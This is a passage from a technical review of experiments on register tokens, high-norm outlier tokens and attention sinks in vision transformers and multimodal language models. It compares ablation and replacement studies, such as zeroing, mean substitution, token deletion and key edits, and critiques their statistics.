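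This argument relies on zeroing the CLS token, the kind of intervention that the rest of the paper shows to be unreliable. In a model without registers, other tokens may use the CLS token as an attention sink, so zeroing it could disrupt the patches regardless of its content. In models with registers, the registers would serve as the sink instead, and zeroing the CLS token would do little. The paper reports results for replacing the CLS token with its mean only on classification. Running the same test on segmentation would show whether patches in DINOv2 need the content of the CLS token or only a typical vector at its position.

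### Limits of the register experiments

All of these tests use frozen features, so the encoder's weights stay fixed and only a simple classifier or nearest-neighbour search is applied to its output. Parodi and colleagues leave open whether registers contribute image-specific content during fine-tuning, adaptation from a few examples, or image generation. Overwriting the registers at nearly every layer also can't show whether their content matters at a particular layer.

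The team also measured when zeroing starts to lower classification accuracy, and found a drop only in the last two layers. In DINOv3, zeroing even improved the accuracy of classifiers trained on some middle layers. This timing is hard to interpret because, even in an unaltered model, classifiers get little information from the CLS token before the last two layers, so there is little accuracy to lose.

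Model size also limits the conclusions. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patch tokens only in the three largest DINOv2 sizes, which do not include ViT-Small or ViT-Base. Parodi and colleagues overwrote registers in models of these smaller sizes, whose register-free DINOv2 counterparts may have had no clear outliers to replace. Sun and colleagues set registers to their means in the large and giant models, but measured only classification.

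### The neurons that create high-norm patches

Jiang and colleagues worked directly with patch tokens, in models trained without register tokens. They traced high-norm tokens to individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of the vector h that the MLP computes before applying its output weights. In a mid-sized OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were consistently very active at the patch with the highest norm. These neurons, which the paper calls register neurons, were also active at the image's other high-norm patches and mostly inactive elsewhere.

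To find such neurons automatically, the team located the high-norm patches in a set of images, averaged each neuron's activation over those patches, and selected the most active neurons from the layers before the outliers form. This gave 10 neurons in OpenCLIP and 45 in the large DINOv2 model.

They could then move the outliers. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation in the image, wrote that value at a position of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became a high-norm token and drew the CLS token's attention, and the original outliers disappeared. The same procedure with randomly chosen neurons did not move the outliers, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' high values. The results differ because the register neurons' output weights are concentrated in the few coordinates that become very large.

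### Outliers on an added token

The outliers can also be moved to a position outside the image. Jiang and colleagues appended one extra token to the input, moved the outliers onto it, and called it a test-time register. Unlike a learned register, it is not used in training. The table compares the unaltered models, the same models with the added token, and a DINOv2 model trained with registers. The object discovery rows show the percentage of images in which the LOST algorithm correctly finds an object.

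| Model and task | Unaltered | With added token | Trained with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large, ImageNet classification (%) | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| DINOv2-Large, segmentation (%) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| DINOv2-Large, object discovery (%) | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| OpenCLIP-Base, zero-shot classification (%) | 71.3 | 71.3 | – |
| OpenCLIP-Base, object discovery (%) | 30.8 | 30.9 | – |

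The network kept its accuracy with no high-norm tokens left among the patches, so it doesn't need them at their original positions. The global information also moved to the added token, where a linear probe reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on a high-norm patch in the unaltered model. The added token has no image content of its own, so the global information must come from how the network uses a high-norm token, not from the patch where the token formed.

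The added token started as a vector of zeros, and using random values or the average patch instead made no real difference to the probe. Starting from zeros is harmless because the later layers fill the token in, whereas Parodi and colleagues erased the registers again after each layer.

Adding more tokens helped little. With the outliers spread over five tokens instead of one, the contribution to the other tokens' attention output had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the original. The four learned registers of DINOv2-Large were harder to merge, and a single vector built from the largest value in each coordinate across the four reproduced their joint contribution with a similarity of only 0.834. Learned registers may therefore do more than hold a few large numbers, which is another reason not to treat them as equivalent to outliers in a model without registers.

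Jiang and colleagues also added a token to the CLIP encoder of a multimodal model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, and did not pass it on to the language model, which then received visual tokens without the encoder's outliers. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single benchmark changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model therefore did not need the encoder's high-norm tokens for these benchmarks, although the encoder itself still had an outlier in the added token.

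### Removing outliers without a replacement

The closest counterpart to the zero and mean comparison for high-norm patch tokens is a smaller experiment in the same paper. Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons in OpenCLIP-Base to zero at every position and gave the outliers nowhere else to form. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then added a fixed key k′ and value v′ to each attention head, which changes the attention output for a query q to

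o = (Σ_j e^(s_j) v_j + e^(s′) v′) / (Σ_j e^(s_j) + e^(s′)), with s′ = q · k′/√d

where s_j is the usual score of token j. The vectors k′ and v′ were averages over 1,000 images, taken from the added token of the earlier experiment. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, with no high-norm token left anywhere in the network.

Unlike overwriting whole tokens, this design keeps a patch's ordinary content when its register neurons are silent, so the loss of 15.7 points can't come from missing information about that patch. Since k′ and v′ are the same for every image, they can't restore global information that an outlier held about a particular image. The network therefore lost a constant contribution to attention. The evidence covers one model and one task, and Jiang and colleagues describe the method as preliminary.

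Sun and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-2 with fixed keys and values of this kind, and the model reached normal performance without developing massive activations. It is less clear whether this works in general, since Owen and colleagues found it ineffective in some text models.

### What the original patch loses

Moving an outlier onto a patch also seems to suppress the patch's own content. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes the model name the word instead of the object. Jiang and colleagues took about 1,000 such photographs, located the text with character-recognition software, and moved the outliers onto the patches that contained it. This reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text in the image itself reduced it to 7.6%.

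Turning the text patches into high-norm tokens was about as effective as hiding the text from the model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the local information at those positions is lost from the computation rather than moved elsewhere. This fits the probe results, in which high-norm patches held less pixel detail than ordinary ones, and adds evidence about what the network can use. The measure is narrow because an attack can fail even when the other tokens retain some trace of the word. The test also placed high-norm tokens on text, where they might never form naturally.

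If natural outliers lose their local content in the same way, ablating one after it has formed can't show what its patch would have contributed. A small effect could mean that the patch showed only plain sky, or that the encoder had already discarded its content. Moving the outlier elsewhere before it forms tests the patch better, because the patch keeps its content. The gains in segmentation and object discovery in DINOv2-Large are consistent with some recovery of local detail, although object discovery may improve simply because no extreme vectors distort the comparison between patches.

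### Overwriting high-norm patches in the last layers

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) replaces high-norm patch tokens in CLIP's ViT-Large. Its method detects tokens with massive activations and other artifact tokens after they form, then overwrites them in the final layers with ordinary tokens from nearby. This improved image-caption matching on every reported measure, by 0.1 to 2.3 points, on two collections of captioned photographs. The paper's explanation is that leftover outliers draw the CLS token's attention away from useful patches while it gathers information for its final state.

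The improvement contrasts with the drop that Sun and colleagues found when they zeroed two activations in a CLIP model of the same size. They zeroed the massive activations at layer 13, just as they appeared, with almost half the network still to run. The replacement experiment acted in the final layers, after the outliers had already influenced most of the computation, and it used real patch vectors instead of zeros. Either the layer or the replacement could explain the different results, and separating them would require a test that varied only one.

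A direct equivalent of the register shuffle would replace a high-norm patch token, at the layer where it forms, with a high-norm token from another image. None of these encoder experiments does this, and it is harder than shuffling registers. Registers occupy the same positions in every image, so the experimenter can swap the third register of one image for the third register of another. High-norm patches vary in number and location, so swapping or averaging by position would mix them with ordinary patches. The experimenter would first have to detect the outliers in each image, then calculate means or draw replacements from outliers only.

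## Removing image tokens from multimodal language models

In most removal experiments on multimodal models, researchers replace or delete some of the visual tokens at the language model's input, after the encoder and connector have processed the image. They then ask the model about the image. Removing high-norm tokens usually changes few answers, while removing the tokens that cover the object being asked about changes many.

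### Three high-norm tokens and 33 object tokens

Neo and colleagues began this line of work in 2024, mainly with LLaVA-1.5. They selected photographs with few labelled objects and a single small instance of the object to be identified. To rule out guesses from context, they covered the object with noise and kept an image only if the model recognised the object in the original but not in the covered version. They then replaced selected visual tokens with the ImageNet mean and asked the model to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?"

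The table gives the percentage of initially correct identifications that became wrong, so higher figures mean more damage. This matches the paper's discussion, but the caption of the paper's table reverses the scale. "Highest gradients" refers to integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to an answer.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description (%) | Yes/no (%) | Question (%) |
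|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.13 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| Random | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Highest gradients | 5 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 6.67 |
| Object | 12.6 | 33.33 | 15.38 | 33.33 |
| Object and adjacent | 33.4 | 71.79 | 51.28 | 86.67 |
| Random | 40 | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 48.72 | 35.90 | 50.00 |
| Random | 250 | 24.39 | 0.00 | 16.67 |

Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object sits mainly in the tokens at its location, and that the language model does not rely primarily on global information in high-norm tokens. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, because replacing 40 random tokens did almost no damage. The evidence for the second is weaker, because replacing so few tokens rarely changes an answer. Replacing even the five tokens with the highest gradients damaged only 2.56% of the descriptions and changed none of the yes/no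 answers. In the description test, the damage per token was about 2.6 points for object tokens and 1.7 for high-norm tokens, a much smaller gap than the one between the totals. The yes/no test is also insensitive, since replacing 250 random tokens, or 43% of the image, changed no answers.

The sample may also have been small. The paper describes a set of 4,318 images, but the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for the high-norm, object and gradient-selected tokens are all multiples of 1/39 in the first two tests and of 1/90 in the third. If the sample was 39 images, a loss of 5.13% is two images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. The evidence from LLaVA-Phi, a second model in the study, is firmer. Its yes/no percentages fit a sample of 488, and replacing the high-norm tokens changed none of those answers, while replacing the object and adjacent tokens changed 86.48% of them.

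When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens for an object and its surroundings, most of the high-norm tokens presumably stayed in place, yet LLaVA-1.5 got 87% of the questions wrong. The information in those high-norm tokens was therefore rarely enough to identify a small object. This may not hold for questions about a whole scene, such as whether a photograph shows a kitchen, because the study used only images in which the context did not reveal the object.

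### Comparisons with equal numbers of tokens

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, ran a larger test on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5. They used 2,248 labelled objects in 1,720 images, again keeping only cases in which the models failed without the object in the image. The model lists the objects it sees in the classification task and gives the coordinates of a box around one object in the localization task. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold. The score averages the results for thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

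| Tokens replaced by the mean | Share of image (%) | LLaVA-7B, localization (%) | LLaVA-7B, classification (%) | LLaVA-13B, localization (%) | LLaVA-13B, classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.34 | 58.10 | 46.98 | 65.30 |
| High-norm | 1 | 35.07 | 59.48 | 46.53 | 64.95 |
| Random | 1 | 35.52 | 57.98 | 46.74 | 64.86 |
| Inner part of object | 1 | 34.71 | 57.78 | 47.09 | 65.21 |
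| Highest gradients | 1 | 31.54 | 52.67 | 38.80 | 60.36 |
| Whole object | 8 | 5.92 | 19.44 | 7.37 | 31.41 |

Replacing the high-norm tokens had about as little effect as replacing the same share of random ones. The test could detect larger effects, because replacing the 1% of tokens with the highest gradients lowered localization by 3.8 points in LLaVA-7B and 8.2 in LLaVA-13B. In InternVL3.5-8B, replacing the high-norm tokens, which made up about 4% of the image, left localization unchanged at 72.64%, while replacing the 4% with the highest gradients lowered it to 43.64%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues calculated these gradients from the correct answer to each question, so the drops show roughly how much replacing a well-chosen set of tokens can lower localization.

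Replacing the inner part of an object was also harmless. The object tokens around it can supply the same information, so this result does not show that the inner part holds none. Part of the null result has a simpler cause, which is that small objects had no inner part to replace. The inner part is what remains after shrinking the object by two tokens on every side, so nothing remains of an object fewer than five tokens across.

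Redundancy is clearer in InternVL3.5, which receives many images twice, as a small overview and as a set of detailed tiles. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview lowered classification performance by 9.5 points, and replacing them in the tiles lowered it by 6.6, but replacing both lowered it by 50.1. An experimenter who replaced only one set would greatly underestimate how much the model depends on object tokens.

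The evidence for object tokens comes from copying them as well as removing them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen object tokens into the positions around an object, and the predicted boxes grew to match the enlarged area. General disruption would make the boxes worse, but it would not enlarge them by the right amount.

### A loss that does not depend on the number of tokens

*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) applied the same design to video questions in four LLaVA models. It kept only questions the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before any replacement was 100%. Replacing the object's tokens, 354 on average, lowered accuracy on open-ended questions to about 18% in the two LLaVA-NeXT models and to 40.5% and 60.8% in the two LLaVA-OneVision models. Replacing high-norm tokens, 13 on average, lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 2.0 points in LLaVA-NeXT, but by 15.3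 and 9.7 points in LLaVA-OneVision.

The 15.3-point loss from 13 tokens probably does not measure the information those tokens hold, because replacing random tokens in the same model caused similar losses: 14.8 points for 100 tokens, 15.1 for 500 and 14.7 for 900. The loss more likely comes from answers that were only just correct and change under almost any disturbance. The sample contained only correct answers, so every such change counted as a loss, with no gains to offset it.

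In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the object's visual tokens with the language model's own vector for the object's name, such as "towel". In their example, accuracy recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%, while a wrong name lowered it. The content at those positions therefore matters, but a model asked which object appears in a video could copy the name it was given.

### Replacing one of two objects

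The same tokens can be essential for one task and nearly irrelevant to another. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) used photographs of two objects and replaced the tokens of one. The model then had to locate each object and choose their spatial relation from four options. The study shows how much a null result depends on the task, though it did not test high-norm tokens.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the target object's tokens lowered localization accuracy from 84.53% to 19.60%, but relation accuracy only from 96.11% to 94.79%. Also replacing the ring of tokens around the object lowered the two figures to 2.55% and 89.74%. When the same number of random tokens was replaced instead, relation accuracy was 94.51%.

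Relation accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B was equally stable, but this means nothing because it started at 24.82%, and random guessing among four options gives 25%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models can judge spatial relations from a coarse layout without locating objects precisely. The design may have made these judgements easier, because the second object was still intact, and in a photograph of two objects, the position of one is a clue to the position of the other. The block of identical mean vectors also leaves an outline of the missing object in the grid. When the team instead blocked the text's attention to the object tokens in every layer, which hides that outline from the text, performance fell further, and relation accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-13B dropped towards chance.

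### The cutoff and the mean vector

All three studies that tested high-norm tokens selected them with a cutoff of two standard deviations above the mean. This cutoff does not separate real outliers from ordinary variation. If the norms of 576 tokens followed a normal distribution, with no outliers, about 13 would lie above it. Extreme tokens can also keep milder outliers below the cutoff by enlarging the standard deviation. Suppose 570 tokens have a norm of 50, three have a norm of 100 and three have a norm of 500. The mean is then 52.6 and the standard deviation 32.6, so the cutoff is about 118 and the three tokens with a norm of 100 are not selected.

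In LLaVA-1.5, the cutoff probably selected mostly real outliers. It selected 3.1 tokens per image, close to the average of 2.6 sinks originating in the encoder that Choi and colleagues found by looking for a massive coordinate. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) also found three to five tokens per image with very high norms in the encoder. But the cutoff misses sinks that originate in the language model, about seven per layer by Choi and colleagues' count, so similar information about the scene may remain after the replacement.

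The mean vector that Neo and colleagues inserted is shorter than the visual tokens are on average. If many vectors of length L have an average cosine similarity of c with one another, the length of their mean is about

‖mean‖ ≈ L√c

For c = 0.25, the mean has half the norm of the vectors. Replacing a token that has five times the norm of its neighbours with the mean would therefore reduce its norm to a tenth of the original, so this replacement changes the norm most in the high-norm tokens under study.

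Normalisation removes part of this change from the input to attention, but a layer's update still changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that shrinking all visual tokens to a hundredth of their length made the early layers transform them far more and worsened the model's understanding of images.

This flaw does not undermine the null results for high-norm tokens, because the models still answered as before when the replacement removed both the tokens' content and most of their excess norm. The flaw also probably doesn't explain the damage from replacing object tokens, since inserting the same mean vector at 40 random positions had almost no effect.

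### What the encoder has already passed on

Replacing a token at the language model's input cannot undo its earlier influence on the other tokens. Let u be the vector of a high-norm token inside the encoder, x_s the same token at the encoder's output, and x₁, x₂ and so on the other tokens there. Attention in the remaining encoder layers makes all of these depend on u:

answer = A(x_s(u), x₁(u), x₂(u), …)

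Replacing x_s changes only the first term. The other terms still include any contribution from u, so the experiment measures only the high-norm token's direct effect on the language model. Measuring the token's total effect would require changing u and rerunning the rest of the encoder.

In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, other tokens can attend to the outliers for about ten layers before any of these experiments intervenes. Jiang and colleagues found that silencing the outliers inside a CLIP encoder lowered accuracy, but withholding them only from the language model did not. Replacing high-norm tokens at the language model's input resembles the second intervention, so it might have no effect even if the model's encoder would fail without them.

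The object experiments suggest that the encoder spreads image content too. In Neo and colleagues' description test, replacing an object's own tokens eliminated 33.33% of identifications, and replacing the adjacent tokens as well eliminated 71.79%. The adjacent tokens probably received information about the object through attention in the encoder, although imprecise object boundaries may explain part of the increase.

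The language model can also put information back into a token's position after the token is replaced. Neo and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the visual tokens' intermediate vectors into words. They sometimes found numbers at background tokens, which may have been counts of the objects in the image. After they replaced those tokens at the input, the numbers still appeared there and the model's description stayed the same. The language model had presumably written the numbers there using information from elsewhere.

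None of the token-replacement experiments in this section compares zeros with plausible replacements inside the encoder of a complete multimodal model. Only such a comparison could show whether the final answers get worse because content is missing or because the tokens were set to zero.

### Deleting sinks and "dead" tokens

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* makes the strongest case that many visual tokens are useless. The paper sorts LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens into three groups. Sink tokens include those that become sinks in the encoder and those that become sinks in the language model. "Dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, look much the same in every image and receive little attention. The rest are "alive" tokens, whose vectors are closer to word vectors. The team deleted each group of tokens at the language model's input instead of replacing them. The table gives average scores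 on several kinds of benchmark, where "finding objects" means locating the object that a phrase describes.

| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text | Finding objects | Avoiding hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Encoder-born sinks | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Language-model-born sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
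| Both kinds of sink | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| The same number of alive tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Deleting the dead tokens did no harm and raised the score for finding objects by 3.7 points. Deleting the same number of alive tokens lowered the average by 2.6 points, so the benchmarks could detect a loss of that size. There was no matching control for the sinks, and deleting any other set of so few tokens might also have changed little.

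After the visual sinks that form in the language model were deleted, the attention they had received went to text sinks in the prompt rather than to ordinary visual tokens. This prevents the surge in other tokens' contributions that can follow the loss of a sink. A vision encoder has no text sinks to receive that attention, which may be one reason why deleting sinks is harmless in the language model while zeroing outliers in an encoder can be destructive.

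The paper also interprets sinks that originate in the encoder as redundant placeholders without image-specific meaning. It bases this on the deletion results and on the cosine similarity between different images' average sink vectors, which is above 0.99. But a few very large coordinates can produce such a high similarity even when the rest of the vector varies, as Lappe and Giese found for registers in DINOv2.

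Probes confirm that encoder-born sinks contain information about the image. Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the average of an image's sink tokens from CLIP and on the average of five ordinary tokens. The classifiers identified the main object 86.5% of the time from the sinks and 51.2% from the ordinary tokens. For the brightness of the scene, the figures were 65.3% and 36.1%, and for the number of objects, 55.5% and 44.7%. The sinks were barely better for identifying which quarter of the image an object was in, at 31.0% against 29.5%, where guessing would score 25%. The deletion results therefore show that LLaVA-1.5 can do without encoder-born sinks on these benchmarks, but not that the sinks contain no information about the image.

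The two papers also seem to disagree about attention. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* states that the language model largely disregards encoder-born sinks. Luo and colleagues found that each sink received 1.13% of the attention, about seven times the 0.15% that an ordinary visual token received. Both descriptions may be fair, because an image has few of these sinks. Four of them would together receive less than 5% of the attention.

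### Global and local questions

Luo and colleagues argue that encoder-born sinks help the language model answer some questions and hurt its answers to others. They took 600 pairs of images and questions from standard benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much the question concerned the image as a whole. They then gave the language model either the encoder-born sinks alone or all the other visual tokens. With the sinks alone, it did well on questions about the whole image, mainly when the image was simple. Removing the sinks improved its answers to questions about local detail.

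The experiments show that a few sinks can be enough to answer some questions, and that the tokens left after deleting the sinks can be enough too. These results are compatible, since neither set is necessary if both contain the answer. Some questions may not require the image at all, so the sink-only scores should be compared with scores from the question text alone.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues kept every token but moved the sinks that originate in the encoder to the front of the visual sequence, where the causal mask lets all the other visual tokens attend to them. The table gives scores before and after this change on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs.

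| Model | MathVista, before | MathVista, after | TextVQA, before | TextVQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 62.9 | 63.3 | 73.47 | 73.17 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 43.1 | 43.5 | 65.24 | 64.05 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 37.2 | 37.7 | 64.20 | 64.34 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 49.4 | 51.2 | 61.49 | 60.65 |

MathVista scores rose in all four models, while TextVQA scores fell in three. This fits the idea that sinks help with global reasoning and interfere with local detail, but most of the changes are small. Moving the sinks also changes the order of the visual sequence, which could affect the scores regardless of what the sinks contain.

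Luo and colleagues also trained new models with one connector for sinks, another for ordinary tokens, and a module that selects or weights the two groups. The average score on four benchmarks rose by up to 5.79 points in a 3-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.21 points in LLaVA-7B. These models learned to use the sinks through a new connector, so the gains show what sinks can contribute but don't measure how much existing models use them.

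### Changing the balance in one layer

Choi and colleagues kept all the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and rescaled their keys in one layer at a time. They multiplied the keys of sinks that arise in the vision encoder by s and the keys of all other visual tokens by 1 − s. They tried eleven values of s from 0 to 1 and recorded the best result for each type of question.

On MMStar, a benchmark of visual questions, the best setting raised accuracy by 6.49 points on fine-grained perception and 7.07 points on logical reasoning. On coarse perception, even the best setting in each block of four layers lowered accuracy by 1.87 to 4.27 points. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which sinks support general understanding of the scene but can crowd out local detail.

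The reported gains are probably too high because the team used the test questions to pick the best layer and setting. The changes come in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 questions of each type, so a gain of 6.49 points is about 16 questions.

The loss on coarse perception is hard to attribute to the sinks. The two multipliers add up to one, but both equal one in the unmodified model, so no value of s reproduces it. Setting s = 0.5 halves the keys of every visual token. At s = 0 only the sinks' keys change, but a zero key gives a token a score of zero instead of blocking it, so the sinks would still receive more attention than any token with a negative score.

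To avoid choosing settings on the test questions, Choi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the balance for each input. They used 10,000 general examples and kept the rest of the model fixed. In layer 10, the best single layer overall, the network raised accuracy by about 0.7 points on MMStar and 2.14 on CVBench, a benchmark of counting, depth, distance and spatial relations. A general adapter with the same number of parameters, trained as a control, raised accuracy by 0.70 points on MMStar but lowered it by 5.30 on CVBench, so only the CVBench result suggests a benefit specific to sinks.

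On CVBench's counting questions, the network learned to multiply the sinks' keys in this layer by only about 0.05, and the model counted better when it gave the sinks little weight. Yet in Choi and colleagues' probes, the sinks' advantage over ordinary tokens was largest for the number of objects.

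## Disabling attention sinks without removing their tokens

### Masking sinks and moving their attention

Replacing or deleting a sink token removes both its content and the attention it draws. An experimenter can instead leave the token in place and change only where the attention goes. In 2025, Kang and colleagues tried both approaches on image tokens that had large values in the text sink's coordinates (φ ≥ 20). According to Ngnawé and colleagues' summary, masking these tokens had little effect on the tasks they tested. Kang and colleagues then kept the sinks and, in selected heads, moved the attention they received to other image tokens. This improved visual understanding and reduced hallucinations (statements about things that are not in the picture).

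Zhang and colleagues, who identify sinks by comparing their keys with the text sink's key, repeated the redistribution on two newer models. If the sinks hold a total attention weight A_s and the other image tokens hold A_o, the weight a_j of each of those other tokens becomes

a_j × (A_s + A_o)/A_o

When the sinks hold 60% of the attention on the image, every other image token's weight rises 2.5-fold. Sinks often have short value vectors, so the change replaces a small contribution with a larger one. An improvement would therefore show that the model benefits from a stronger image signal, not that the sinks did harm.

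In this replication, attention on the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy on V*, the benchmark of small details in large images, stayed flat in both. The result was the same whether the team changed every head or only those that gave more than half their attention to the image. The test shows that a model can attend more to the right object without answering more questions correctly. It doesn't refute Kang and colleagues' gains, because it used a different sink detector and different models.

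### Changing one direction of the key

Zhang and colleagues also developed an edit that stops a token from acting as a sink and lets the attention settle wherever softmax sends it. Let û be the text sink's key, scaled to length one, and let m be the median of k · û over all the image tokens' keys k. For each image token they identify as a sink, the key changes to

k_j − (k_j · û − m) û

The edit sets the component of the token's key along the text sink's direction to that of a typical image key, and leaves the key's other components and the token's query and value unchanged. The team applied it in every layer and key-value head to image tokens whose keys had a centred cosine above 0.5 with the text sink's key, but skipped any layer where more than 2% of the image tokens qualified.

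The table shows the effects on V*. "Same answer" is the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer before and after the edit. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer before and after the edit. It is zero if those probabilities did not change.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token (%) | Text sink's share of question attention (%) | Accuracy (%) | Same answer (%) | KL |
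|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 → 4 | 57 → 67 | 73 → 73 | 99 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 → 5 | 54 → 68 | 73 → 73 | 98 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34 → 5 | 44 → 65 | 71 → 68 | 94 | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57 → 2 | 40 → 51 | 50 → 50 | 97 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4 → 3 | 63 → 63 | 68 → 61 | 81 | 0.039 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15 → 13 | – | 68 → 65 | 85 | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 → 30 | – | 44 → 44 | 96 | 0.031 |
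| Gemma-4-E2B | 41 → 39 | – | 39 → 36 | 78 | 0.132 |

The first four models have strong visual sinks and use full attention, so every token can attend to all earlier ones. In these models, the edit removed the sinks and hardly affected the answers. If two words were equally likely, a divergence of 0.004 would mean that one word's probability rose from 50% to about 54%, and a divergence of 0.531 would mean that it rose to about 90%. The largest loss of accuracy was three points in InternVL3.5-8B, or about six of V*'s 191 questions. Two unedited runs of Qwen3-VL-2B differed by two points, so a loss of three may be little more than noise. On HR-Bench, another set of questions about high-resolution images, accuracy in the four models changed by at most one point.

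V* answers are a single letter, which could hide changes that would show up in longer text. The team therefore also had InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B write out their reasoning for up to 192 tokens on 60 questions. The divergence stayed at a few thousandths per token and did not grow as the text got longer, but it was still about ten times the divergence caused by switching attention software alone.

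### Where the freed attention goes

In the four full-attention models, the text sink gained 10 to 21 percentage points of the question's attention. Much of this follows from softmax. Suppose a token gives 57% of its attention to the text sink, 15% to image sinks and 28% to everything else. If the image sinks' weight drops to zero, the remaining weights all grow by a factor of 1/0.85. The text sink had the largest weight, so it gains the most, rising to 67% while everything else rises to 33%.

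The return of attention to the text sink is therefore weak evidence that the image sinks had "borrowed" it, as the paper's title puts it. The similarity between the two kinds of sink is better evidence. In these four models, an image sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and points in a similar direction to the text sink's, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8, so moving attention from an image sink to the text sink replaces one short vector with a similar one.

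Under softmax, the object should also have gained some attention, but it did not, probably because the heads that attend most to sinks attend little to the object. A head that gives 80% of its image attention to sinks typically gives the object a tenth of its uniform share, while heads that give sinks less than half can give the object 10 to 30 times its uniform share.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the image sinks add to the attention output in the layer where they are strongest. In the table, a value of 1 means that the contribution vector is as long as the whole output vector. Values can exceed 1 because contributions can partly cancel each other.

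| Model | Image sinks' share of image attention (%) | Image sinks' contribution | Text sink's contribution | Cosine between outputs with and without image sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
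| Gemma-4-E4B | 65 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the sinks take much of the attention on the image and pass on very little, which explains why the answers stayed stable. The stable answers alone are weaker evidence that the sinks contribute little, because some tests on V* barely respond to any change. For example, when the team kept only a quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens from layer 20 onward, no answer changed. Dropping the sinks as part of that cut was also harmless, but this is weak evidence about the sinks because dropping most of the image was harmless too.

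The attention map changed far more than the answers did. Before the edit, the most-attended image token never lay on the relevant object in these four models. Afterwards it did on 16 to 72% of images, because the sinks no longer drew more attention than the object. The team used the new map to choose which part of the image to enlarge while the model was reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged part missed the object in 10% of cases with the new map and in 78% with the original. An experimenter who uses the original map to select tokens for ablation would likewise remove sinks instead of the object.

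### When the edit creates a sink

Results on Pixtral-12B show why the edit moves keys to the median rather than to zero. The model's image keys generally point away from the text sink's key, so a key with no component in that direction stands out from the others. Setting the component to zero only halved the sink's share of the image attention, from 49% to 25%, whereas moving it to the median removed the share completely. Zeroing the component in randomly chosen ordinary tokens turned them into sinks, raising their share from 0 to 56%.

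Something similar happened in Qwen3-VL-2B, even with the median. This model has only weak visual sinks, yet the edit lowered its accuracy by 7 points on V* and by 13 to 14 on HR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues traced the loss to layer 2, where the edit changed keys that were only slightly aligned with the text sink's and created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. When they left the first quarter of the layers alone, accuracy was 65%, close to the 66% of a second unedited run, and 98% of answers stayed the same. The loss is therefore not evidence that small models depend on their sinks.

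### Image sinks that contribute in Gemma-4

In the sliding-window layers of the Gemma-4 models, where the question tokens cannot attend to the text sink, image tokens act as sinks instead. Unlike the sinks in the full-attention models, they have value vectors of ordinary length. Leaving them out of the calculation rotated the attention output by about 48° in Gemma-4-12B and by almost 90° in Gemma-4-E2B.

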